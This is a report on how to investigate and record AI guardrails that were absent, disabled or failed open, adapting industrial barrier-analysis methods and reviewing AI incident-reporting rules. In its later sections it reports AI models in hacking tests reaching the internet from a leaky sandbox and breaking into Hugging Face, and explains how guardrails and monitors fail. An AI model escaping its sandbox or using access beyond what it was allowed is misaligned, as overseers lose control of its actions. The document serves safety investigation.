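Tripod Beta, which grew out of research that Shell funded, is one of the best-known investigation methods. The Energy Institute's *The Tripod Beta user guide* (2023) divides an investigation into three stages. The investigator works out what happened, then which barriers should have prevented it, and finally why those barriers did not work. A barrier can be effective, failed or missing. Wolters Kluwer's *Effortlessly organize the evidence* adds a rare fourth state, "inadequate", for a barrier that worked as designed but could not stop the events.

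A car's seat belt is effective if it saves the driver, has failed if the driver left it unfastened or the buckle jammed, is inadequate if the crash was too violent for any belt, and is missing if the car should have had one and didn't.

For each failed barrier, the investigator then traces a "causation path". Wolters Kluwer describes this as an immediate cause (a human act), a precondition that made the act more likely, and an underlying cause in the organisation. At the garden-supplies retailer, the immediate cause was that an engineer set the guardrail to log-only mode. The precondition was that the guardrail kept blocking questions about fertiliser, and the underlying cause might be that no rule required an end date for such changes.

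BowTie Pro, a program based on Tripod, links a missing barrier directly to an underlying cause, without an immediate cause. This suits the travel company's case, because nobody disabled or changed the guardrail on PDF uploads. The program can also record that a barrier was untested because another one worked. However, it marks every barrier as failed by default and has no "unknown" option, so an investigator who never finds out whether an output check ran could leave a record that it failed.

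Wolters Kluwer's software includes its version of Tripod and a looser method called Barrier Failure Analysis. The looser method has events, barriers and three levels of explanation for each barrier, but no preset categories of cause. Wolters Kluwer argues that no standard list would suit every organisation, and advises each one to test and revise its own list. An AI developer could add a category for "timed out and failed open", but another developer would probably choose different categories, and then nobody could combine the two sets of records.

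The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) relies on written descriptions. Its example barrier analysis is a worksheet with four columns that describe what the barriers were, how each performed, why it failed and how it affected the incident. In the example, a pipefitter's jackhammer hit a 13,200-volt cable. The engineering drawings were preliminary and did not show the cable. Nobody requested an excavation permit, because the pipefitters and the planner did not know they needed one. The pipefitter wore no suitable protective equipment, and the job's hazard controls did not call for any.

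The worksheet clearly describes each of these different problems, but anyone who wanted to know how often workers skip a barrier would have to read every worksheet. The Department also writes that barriers can fail because staff deactivate them, intentionally or not, so a disabled guardrail would count as a failed barrier.

*Barriers and root cause analysis* (2018) sets out a simpler scheme with three categories. A barrier failed if it was in place and operational but did not prevent the accident. It was "not used" if it was available but workers chose not to use it, and otherwise it did not exist.

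Verschoor and Zitman (2019), in *Opportunities to Enhance Barrier Management Through Incident Analysis*, describe Scenario-based Incident Registration, a method for minor incidents and near misses, which are too numerous to investigate fully. An employee picks the operation and the scenario from existing bow-tie diagrams, then marks each barrier on that line as functioned correctly, failed, or not applicable. If a barrier failed, the employee answers a follow-up question, written for that barrier, about the reason. In their example, a restricted area around a crane, the possible reasons are that nobody set the area up and that somebody ignored it, so this scheme counts a barrier that nobody put in place as failed. The software adds the answers from each incident to the original bow-tie.

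### Three absent guardrails in each scheme

The table applies the schemes to three of the invented cases from earlier.

| Scheme | Homework app (fail-open) | Garden retailer (disabled) | Travel company (undeployed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod Beta | Failed or inadequate | Failed | Missing, if good practice called for it |
| Barrier Failure Analysis | Cause in the company's own categories | Cause in the company's own categories | Cause in the company's own categories, if the investigator adds the barrier |
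| Four-column worksheet | Written description | Written description; counts as failed | Written description; counts as missing |
| Failed, not used, did not exist | Failed, though the definition fits badly | Not used | Did not exist |
| Scenario-based registration | Failed, plus a reason | Failed, plus a reason | Failed, not applicable, or no entry |

The schemes differ most clearly on the retailer's case. Only the three-way scheme separates a guardrail that somebody switched off from one that broke. Tripod and scenario-based registration classify both as failures and distinguish them only by cause, so a manager who counted failed barriers would count an engineer's decision to disable a guardrail together with server crashes.

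"Not used" applies only when somebody chose not to use the barrier. It doesn't fit Facebook's case, where systems identified harmful posts and then didn't demote them, though nobody had decided on that. The category also covers both approved and careless decisions. Anthropic left its classifiers out of hacking tests for a stated reason and relied on a sandbox instead, while the retailer's engineer forgot to turn blocking back on, but both guardrails would be recorded as "not used". None of these schemes has a standard state for a barrier that is off with permission while another measure compensates for it.

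For the homework app, the answer depends on what the investigator counts as the barrier. If the barrier is the classifier alone, it failed, because it returned nothing within 800 milliseconds. If the barrier also includes the gateway, it did what its developers had set it to do and forwarded the message when time ran out, and a Tripod analyst could reasonably call it inadequate.

Both states can also describe a missed detection, because a classifier that misreads a disguised request has either failed or reached the limits of its design. A company that recorded only the Tripod state therefore couldn't tell classifier timeouts from misjudgements. The three-way scheme has the same weakness. Its "in place and operational" category, which suits a missed detection, is a poor fit for an overloaded classifier, but neither of the other categories fits any better.

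Scenario-based registration is weakest on the travel company's problem because the employee sees only the barriers already drawn on the bow-tie. If the diagram has one input check for all messages, an employee might mark it as failed, or might decide that it doesn't apply to PDFs and choose "not applicable", which would remove the gap from the failure statistics. If uploads have their own line with no guardrail on it, the employee has nothing to assess. Verschoor and Zitman acknowledge a related limit, that some information can get lost when a generic bow-tie is used to record a specific incident.

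### A guardrail nobody had planned

The travel company had a guardrail elsewhere in its app. A protection that nobody at the company had considered is harder to classify. Tripod Beta counts a barrier as missing only if good practice called for it and the organisation hadn't established it.

A good argument for this test is that, without a test of some kind, investigators could list missing barriers endlessly. Suppose a chatbot explains how to build a pipe bomb. A second classifier from another vendor might have stopped it, as might a human reviewer, an identity check, an hour's delay on every answer about chemistry, or a decision not to launch the product. If all of these counted as missing barriers, the length of the list would depend mostly on the investigator's imagination, and comparing incidents would be pointless.

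Common practice in a new field may be poor. AISIX forwards files without screening them, and TrueFoundry doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed answers. If "good practice" means what most companies do, and most companies accept such limits, an unscreened file route doesn't count as a missing barrier. Investigators using the test would then find the fewest missing barriers where practice is weakest.

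The test for a missing barrier also distorts trends. Before July 2026, live monitoring of hacking tests does not seem to have been standard. AISI did not use it, and Anthropic used it only for some high-risk tests. An investigator in June might not have recorded its absence, but one working now probably would. The number of barriers recorded as missing could therefore rise while the hacking tests were getting safer.

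One answer is to judge a company against its own plans. An investigator can check those without having to settle what counts as good practice, which people can dispute indefinitely. BowTie Pro's guide defines a missing barrier as one that plans and procedures specified but nobody established. The guide also tells users to add any barrier that "should have been in place" but was not on the bow-tie, which is closer to the good-practice test.

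Published commitments let outsiders apply this idea too. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If a developer promises monitoring in its framework and runs a test without it, the monitoring was missing by the developer's own standard, whatever its competitors do. But few safeguards would count as missing at a company that promises very little, so investigators who relied on commitments alone would give developers a reason to keep them vague.

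The guardrails a company uses elsewhere in its products are often a better standard, and investigators can apply it even when the company made no promise and the industry has no norm. The travel company screens typed messages for bomb recipes, so it has already decided that this harm justifies a guardrail, and a bomb recipe is just as dangerous in a PDF. The same comparison would work for Grok, because the companies restricted revealing images of real people on X but apparently not in the standalone app.

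It doesn't help when a product has no guardrails anywhere. In that case, an investigator could look at similar products, as Reuters did with Grok's rivals. An investigator can also separate fact from judgement by recording that the route had no guardrail, then naming the standard, if any, that called for one. That way, a gap shared by the whole industry would still be on record when practice improves.

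### AI incident databases and reporting duties

None of the main AI reporting systems has a standard field with fixed answers for whether a guardrail was present, switched on and working. They differ in how much of this information reporters can include elsewhere.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, draws mostly on news stories. An entry describes the incident and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. Researchers at Georgetown University sorted early entries by the nature of the problem: "specification" (the system's behaviour did not match what its designers wanted), "robustness" (it could not cope with its surroundings or inputs) and "assurance" (people could not adequately monitor or control it). A disabled guardrail might belong under assurance, along with many other problems.

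Adding a field for guardrails would be of limited help to this database because journalists seldom see a company's settings. Most entries would be "unknown", including the one for Grok.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025 to let countries compare incidents. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected, the industry, the data and the model. A reporter could mention a guardrail in the description, but no criterion is specifically for the state of a safeguard, so two countries could record the same guardrail timeout too differently for anyone to match the records.

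The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering these cases. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious incidents, with the first report due within two to 15 days depending on the type of harm. They must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any failures or circumventions of their measures against systemic risk. That wording covers a guardrail that timed out, and arguably one that somebody disabled. But a guardrail that the developer never installed on a surface has neither failed nor been circumvented, so the developer could honestly leave it out of that part of the report.

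The code also covers relevant patterns from monitoring, such as near-miss data, which none of the other systems emphasises as much. The answers are free text, though, so they share the drawback of the Department of Energy's worksheet. Someone at the EU's AI Office would have to read and classify every report before counting anything.

SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law specifies only four items for the reporting system: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The last item could help investigators decide where to look, because production guardrails often don't cover internal systems, but it would not show whether a guardrail was off. The list does not prevent the Office from adding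 a question about safeguards.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident also keeps most absent guardrails out of the system, including one that is off for a month without a catastrophe. The definition covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, but only where they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably qualify only under the deception category.

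Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting relies too heavily on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. They propose a more detailed approach that sorts the causes of incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstood request.

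These factors classify causes rather than barriers, so there is no obvious place to record a guardrail's state. However, the paper also proposes that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used, which would give an investigator much of the evidence needed to work out that state. Logs could show a timeout in the homework app, and documentation could show that the travel company had never connected its guardrail to PDFs. Neither would necessarily reveal the retailer's change unless the company also kept a history of its settings.

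### What the missing field costs

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 158 of 1,000 harmful requests met no effective check. Suppose the main model answered all 158. Only 44 of these incidents were missed detections, so even a perfect classifier would have prevented just 28% of them. Another 100, or 63%, happened on surfaces with no guardrail. If a regulator received a report on each incident that said only that a chatbot had given a harmful answer, it might well recommend better classifiers. A field for the guardrail's state would show the regulator how many incidents happened where there was no guardrail.

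Existing software can display data of this kind. CGE Risk's *BowTieXP Software Manual* (2021) describes a bow-tie that shows, for each barrier, the number of linked incidents, the percentage in which it failed, and counts of states "such as broken, missing, unreliable". Users can filter the results by date or by part of the organisation. An AI company could use these filters to check whether missing guardrails become more common after it adds new file types. The program can also link a barrier to the systems it depends on and show whether they are online. The retailer would have to define "online" carefully, because its classifier was running normally but in log-only mode.

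Comparing incidents with the original risk assessment may be more valuable than the counts. *A method for barrier‐based incident investigation* (Pitblado, Potts and colleagues, 2015) describes a technique that links each incident to that assessment to identify where it was too optimistic. If a company assumed that 99% of harmful requests arrive on screened surfaces, but most of its incidents come from unscreened ones, it should doubt that assumption.

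Such data could mislead an AI company in two ways. First, the company could mistake the percentage of incidents in which a guardrail failed for the guardrail's probability of failure on demand. If a guardrail stops 990 of 1,000 harmful requests and the company investigates only the 10 that got through, the diagram will show that the guardrail failed in every case. Second, several barriers in incident reports can correspond to one barrier on the bow-tie. A company that links its app, API and PDF checks to a single box called "input check" would no longer be able to tell which surface was uncovered.

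Reporting near misses would reduce the first problem, because the reports would include barriers that worked. Verschoor and Zitman cite an estimate that near misses are 10 to 100 times as common as accidents, so reporting them would also produce enough data to identify trends much sooner. Verschoor and Zitman worked for the company that sells the registration software, but they discuss a serious objection from the psychologist James Reason. He argued that near-miss reports are too noisy and come too late because they cover only the last steps of a long chain of causes. To address this, Verschoor and Zitman propose combining the reports with audits of the same barriers.

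The objection seems weaker for guardrails than for factories, because a gateway can log near misses without relying on an employee to fill in a form. A near miss here is a harmful request that no guardrail checked but the main model refused. The gateway can also log that the guardrail's verdict was missing, if its developers give "no verdict" a different code from "allow". California's reporting duty would exclude practically all of these cases, so probably only the operator could count them.

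## How to establish and record that a guardrail was absent

An investigation usually starts with a harmful request and the model's answer, which looks the same whether a guardrail approved the request or never ran. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, warns that a successful reply with no block signal doesn't prove that Google's guardrail service screened anything, because Google's platform can skip the screening and continue.

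Routine tests can miss an absent guardrail. Promptfoo's test for harmless prompts passes whenever the system reports no flag, so a company that sends 100 harmless prompts gets 100 passes even if its guardrail is off. A test can reveal that the guardrail is off only if it includes a prompt the guardrail should block.

### Traces of a single request

The best evidence is a recorded verdict for the specific request and proof that the check finished. An application that calls Model Armor directly gets both, because the response includes whether any filter found a match, whether the check as a whole succeeded, and whether each filter ran. If the jailbreak filter crashes while the others run, the result could be "no match" with an overall status of `PARTIAL`. Promptfoo advises treating such a result as indeterminate rather than clean. Requests that reach Model Armor through Google's platform don't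 return this detail, so an investigator needs Google's logs, which someone must have turned on before the incident.

Some products have a separate field for errors. When a check breaks, Mend's library sets `execution_failed=True` but also `enforcement_triggered=False`, because an error isn't a violation. An analyst who looks only at `enforcement_triggered` will count messages whose checks broke as harmless.

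People can easily overlook an error field. A developer posted an example, a model reply from January 2024, in the forum thread *GPT-4 content_filter_error*. The model had finished normally, but a field called `content_filter_result` contained the error "The contents are not filtered", while a second field, `content_filter_results`, was empty. Microsoft's documentation has used both spellings, and software that checked only the plural one would have missed the error. The developer noticed a problem only because the message was also empty.

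The clearest marker comes from the LiteLLM gateway's integration with Prisma AIRS, a guardrail from Palo Alto Networks. According to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, each successful reply has a header that names the guardrail the gateway applied. If the guardrail timed out or had a server error, and the operator had chosen to fail open, the gateway adds `:unscanned` after the name. A header without the name suggests that the gateway never called the guardrail. The `:unscanned` marker also rules out a rejected password or an invalid profile as the cause, because those errors block the request even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

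This header goes to the application, which may not save it. A request can also specify a security profile other than the usual one, and LiteLLM's own example uses one called "dev-allow-all". A request with a profile that allows everything would presumably get the same header as a properly screened one, so the investigator needs to know which profile applied.

### Logs, settings and release records

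If the application kept no records, the investigator can compare the gateway's log with the guardrail's. LiteLLM and Prisma AIRS use the same identifier for ordinary requests, so the entries are easy to match. But when an agent calls an outside tool, the scan of that call may get a new identifier with no link to the original request, and in some configurations the gateway skips the scan altogether. An investigator who searches for the original identifier and finds no scan of the tool call can't yet tell whether the scan was skipped or logged under a new identifier.

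A configuration history can show who changed a setting and when, which would settle the garden-supplies retailer's case in minutes. But it covers only the customer's own changes. Lee (2026), an LG Electronics employee, reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Azure's filter had begun to allow prompts it used to block as highly violent, although LG had changed nothing. One of the prompts asked for news about Yemen. Lee asked Microsoft for a history of changes or logs. The accepted answer describes settings that blocked the prompts and mentions questions about two default filters, but includes no history. Whether or not the vendor changed something, LG's own history would have shown no change, so an investigator should ask the vendor which classifier version and default policy were running on the day of the incident.

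Release records show when a surface went live and whether anyone connected a guardrail to it. For the travel company, the ticket that launched PDF uploads would give the date from which every PDF went unscreened. Descriptions of a system are weaker evidence. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Similarly, a design document that calls for screening all uploads shows only what somebody intended, so investigators need a log or a test to establish whether the screening happened.

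### Whether OpenTelemetry covers guardrails

Traces would be easier to compare if every product recorded guardrails in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity, is developing conventions for generative AI. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they had no official release by 21 August 2026. The operations Wang lists include model calls, planning and tool use, but not guardrail checks. The conventions have an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation. A developer could improvise by recording a guardrail's verdict there, but two companies could easily do it differently.

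Vendors have created their own fields. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails records which check ran, whether it stopped the request and why, and labels some of its field names as outside the OpenTelemetry conventions. Its newer engine records nothing unless the operator turns tracing on. Microsoft has a guardrail "span", a timed record of one operation, that contains the guardrail's name, what it checked, its decision and the reason. The span should sit under the model or tool call that the guardrail protects, so a model call with no guardrail span under it is worth a closer look.

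Microsoft's sample code could mislead investigators. It opens the span with the decision "allow", runs the check, and then changes the decision to "deny". If the check crashed, the span might still contain "allow", unless the software also recorded the error. A developer could avoid this by starting with a value that means "no verdict yet".

### What to infer when logs are missing

A missing log entry is good evidence of an absent guardrail only if the log is otherwise nearly complete. Suppose a gateway fails to call its guardrail on 5% of requests, and the guardrail's log loses one entry in 1,000. If a request has no entry, the probability that the guardrail never ran is

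0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 98%

Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their logs. If this one keeps one entry in ten, the probability drops to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%

That is barely above the 5% the investigator started with, so the missing entry is almost worthless as evidence. It therefore makes sense to check neighbouring requests first. If those from the same minute and surface all have entries, the gap is probably meaningful. If the log is blank for the whole hour, the guardrail may have been down, or only its logging.

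Timing can help show whether a message was checked even when nobody logged a verdict. The homework app's gateway waits up to 0.8 seconds for its input check before it forwards a message. If it forwarded the message after 0.3 seconds, it had probably received a verdict. A delay of almost exactly 0.8 seconds points to a timeout, and a delay of a few milliseconds suggests that the gateway never called the guardrail. Timing doesn't help if the check runs in parallel with the model. Investigators can also compare invoices with traffic. If the gateway forwarded 40,000 messages in a month and the vendor charged for 31,000 checks, at least 9,000 messages went unchecked, though the invoice won't show which.

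Sending the same request again provides little evidence of what happened unless the classifier and settings are known to be the same as on the day of the incident. If the guardrail blocks the request today, it may have been off that day, or the vendor may have improved it since. If it lets the request through today, it may have been on that day and missed the request, or it may have been off.

If the available evidence doesn't establish what happened to the guardrail, the investigator should write "unknown", but can still record which explanations have been ruled out, for example "disabled or failed open; not a missed detection". Investigators who chose the most familiar explanation instead would count every uncertain case as a missed detection, which would distort the company's statistics.

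### Seven questions in order

Once the evidence is in, the investigator can go through seven questions for each guardrail. The first "no" gives the guardrail's state.

| Question | State if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the operator intend a guardrail here? | Not intended | Anthropic's hacking tests |
| 2. Had anyone installed it on this surface? | Undeployed | The travel company's PDF uploads |
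| 3. Was it on and set to act? | Disabled | The garden retailer's log-only mode |
| 4. Did the system call it for this request? | Not called | AISIX, when a request names a group of models |
| 5. Did it answer in time? | Failed open, if the request continued | The homework app |
| 6. Was its verdict correct? | Missed detection | OpenAI's moderation service and disguised medical queries |
| 7. Did the system obey the verdict? | Not enforced | Facebook's missing demotions |

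If every answer is "yes", this guardrail did its job, and the harm came by another route.

To answer the first question, the investigator needs a document from before the incident. If the travel company's safety policy covered everything users send, the guardrail was "undeployed". If the policy mentioned only typed messages, the state is "not intended", and the investigator can add that the company already screened the same content elsewhere.

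After the first "no", the remaining answers are normally "not tested". The homework app's classifier never classified the question about pipe bombs, so the incident provides no evidence about its accuracy. If the company recorded the case as a classifier error, its engineers might spend a month retraining the model when the problem was a timeout. "Not tested" differs from "unknown", which means the step may have happened but the evidence is gone.

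Log-only mode is an exception. The retailer's guardrail counts as disabled because it couldn't block anything, but its classifier still ran and returned the right verdict. Questions 4 to 6 can therefore be answered, and the investigator should keep the answers because they show that turning blocking back on would have stopped this request.

A guardrail can have faults at more than one step in the order. One that was missing from PDF uploads might also be too slow to read them, and nobody would find out until somebody installed it. If investigators test the later steps, they should record the results as claims about what would have happened, separately from what did happen.

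### A record for one guardrail

The record below is new and based on the methods and cases described so far. No standards body has adopted it. An investigator fills in its ten fields once for each guardrail or other barrier. The first example is the homework app, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Input check that blocks requests for dangerous instructions |
| Surface | Typed messages in the phone app |
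| State | Failed open (question 5); questions 6 and 7 not tested |
| Cause | Traffic tripled, the classifier's typical time rose from 0.3 to 2 seconds, and the gateway stopped waiting after 0.8 |
| Who decided, and when | The product lead approved the time limit and the fail-open setting on 3 February |
| Who knew | From 18:55 the on-call engineer knew that the classifier was slow, but not that messages were going through unchecked |
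| Compensating measure | None; the main model kept its safety training |
| Duration and unscreened requests | 18:40 to 21:10 on 11 May; 61,200 of 90,000 messages |
| Counterfactual claim and basis | With enough capacity, the guardrail would probably have blocked the request; the same version did so in 20 of 20 replays |
| Evidence and confidence | State: high (gateway log). Cause: high (classifier timings). Who knew: moderate (one interview) |

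The number of unscreened requests affects how serious the incident looks. The investigation began with one question about pipe bombs, but the same fault affected 61,200 messages. Suppose the company had kept copies and run the classifier on them the next day. The classifier flagged 214, and staff judged seven of those harmful. The main model had refused five of the seven and answered two. Without this check, nobody would have counted the five refusals as near misses. Seven is a minimum, since the classifier probably missed some harmful messages.

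"Who decided" and "who knew" are separate fields because the answers often differ. The product lead chose to fail open but wasn't watching that evening, and the engineer who was watching didn't know about the setting. The engineer didn't act on an alert about slow responses, but might have acted on one that read "messages are going through unchecked".

### Anthropic's July 2026 incidents

The second example covers the production cyber classifiers in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. It includes what Anthropic added on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

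| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware |
| Surface | Cybersecurity tests in an environment built by Irregular |
| State | Not intended (question 1), in all six runs |
| Cause | Deliberate: to measure what the models could do, and because the classifiers flag so much of a hacking test |
| Who decided, and when | Anthropic; person and date unknown |
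| Who knew | Anthropic knew the classifiers were off. By its account, neither company knew that the internet was open |
| Compensating measure | A sandbox, but with an open internet connection. The models kept their safety training |
| Duration and unscreened requests | Six runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work; earliest in April. Total unscreened actions unknown |
| Counterfactual claim and basis | July: released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour (no test described). September: three classifiers triggered on all the transcripts tested |
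| Evidence and confidence | State: high (Anthropic's own statements). Number of incidents: moderate in July, higher after the wider search. Cause of the open connection: low |

The "who knew" entry shows that much of the danger arose because the people who accepted the risk of running without classifiers did not know that the sandbox was open.

The sandbox needs its own record. Anthropic intended it and Irregular had built it, but it did not cut the models off from the internet, so the first "no" comes at question 3. In July, Anthropic attributed the open connection both to a "misconfiguration" and to a "misunderstanding" between the companies. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes the access as unintentional and promises to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly. It adds that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests, though it doesn't blame the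 deadline. An automatic check could catch a technician's wrong network setting, but if the two companies had different ideas of what the setting should be, they need a written agreement, because the check would only confirm whichever idea its author had. The public accounts don't settle which happened, so the cause should be recorded as "unknown".

The field for the counterfactual claim would have been useful in July, when a blank under "basis" would have made it obvious that Anthropic had described no test. Investigators should keep the July entry and add the later one with its date, so readers can see what people knew when they made their first decisions.

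Anthropic's first search missed one incident, and checking only a small sample would have been much less reliable. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of containing an incident. When incidents are this rare, finding none in a sample is weak evidence that none occurred.

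### Hindsight and deliberate choices

With hindsight, a list of "missing" guardrails can make ordinary decisions look reckless. Recording each guardrail's state helps limit this because the state describes only what was running when the request arrived. "Undeployed" doesn't imply negligence. To allege negligence, an investigator must cite a policy, a public commitment or a known risk from before the incident.

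But separating state from cause doesn't completely remove hindsight bias, because the investigator still chooses which guardrails to ask about. The investigator can limit that choice fairly by starting with the barriers on the company's existing bow-tie diagram, then adding the guardrails the company used against the same harm on other surfaces. Protections nobody had thought of can go in the recommendations instead. This approach will sometimes be too lenient on a company that planned very little.

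The record doesn't call the absence of Anthropic's classifiers a "failure". Anthropic chose to test without them for a good reason, and managers could also rightly object that the word would be unfair and might discourage useful tests. The record gives the state as "not intended" and the cause as a deliberate decision, and any criticism falls on the compensating measure. If the sandbox had been sealed, the same two entries would describe a reasonable test.

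The record should include deliberate choices to go without a guardrail. A decision is often the easiest part of an incident to change, and readers who see only the accidental faults can't judge whether the decision was sound. Statistics should still list deliberate and accidental absences separately. Otherwise, a company that runs many well-contained tests without guardrails will look worse than one that repeatedly forgets to turn them on.

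The field for who decided can give a role, such as "product lead", which preserves information about the decision without naming anybody. This makes it compatible with a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for faults in a system instead of people to punish. Anthropic cites this tradition when it says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were entirely its own. That is generous to Irregular and probably a good way to get repairs done quickly, but it doesn't establish who had the authority to open the connection or what that person had been told.

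### Matching the repair to the state

Each state needs a different repair.

| State | Repair | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not intended | Review the decision; strengthen the compensating measure | Try to defeat the compensating measure |
| Undeployed | Install the guardrail; check coverage before each launch | Send a prompt it must block by that exact route |
| Disabled | Switch it on; give every exemption an end date | Send a prompt it must block and confirm that the model never receives it |
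| Not called | Make the guardrail run by default | Repeat the request with the same model name and options |
| Failed open | Add capacity; change the time limit or fail closed | Slow the classifier down on purpose |
| Missed detection | Retrain it, or change the threshold or policy | Use new examples of the same kind of harm |
| Not enforced | Repair the link between verdict and action | Count "block" verdicts that still led to an answer |

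The tests matter because a general check can pass both before and after a useless repair. If the homework app's engineers send a question about pipe bombs when traffic is low, the guardrail will block it, as it would have before the incident. They have to recreate the overload to learn whether the repair works.

When the choice of guardrail doesn't carry over to tool calls, those calls go unscreened. LiteLLM recommends a dedicated guardrail for them that is on by default. The fix has to cover the tool call itself, because the guardrail on the original message may have been working.

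Turning on a missing guardrail can be the wrong fix. In Anthropic's case, switching on the production classifiers would have stopped the hacking tests, and Irregular found that most existing classifiers and monitoring tools flag the legitimate parts of such exercises. Besides adding a monitor for escape attempts, Anthropic wants its partners to have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before a test. It also wants them to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

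Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new ones. These controls address question 3, where someone wrongly believes a guardrail is on. They would not have changed the July incidents, because the company left the classifiers off on purpose.
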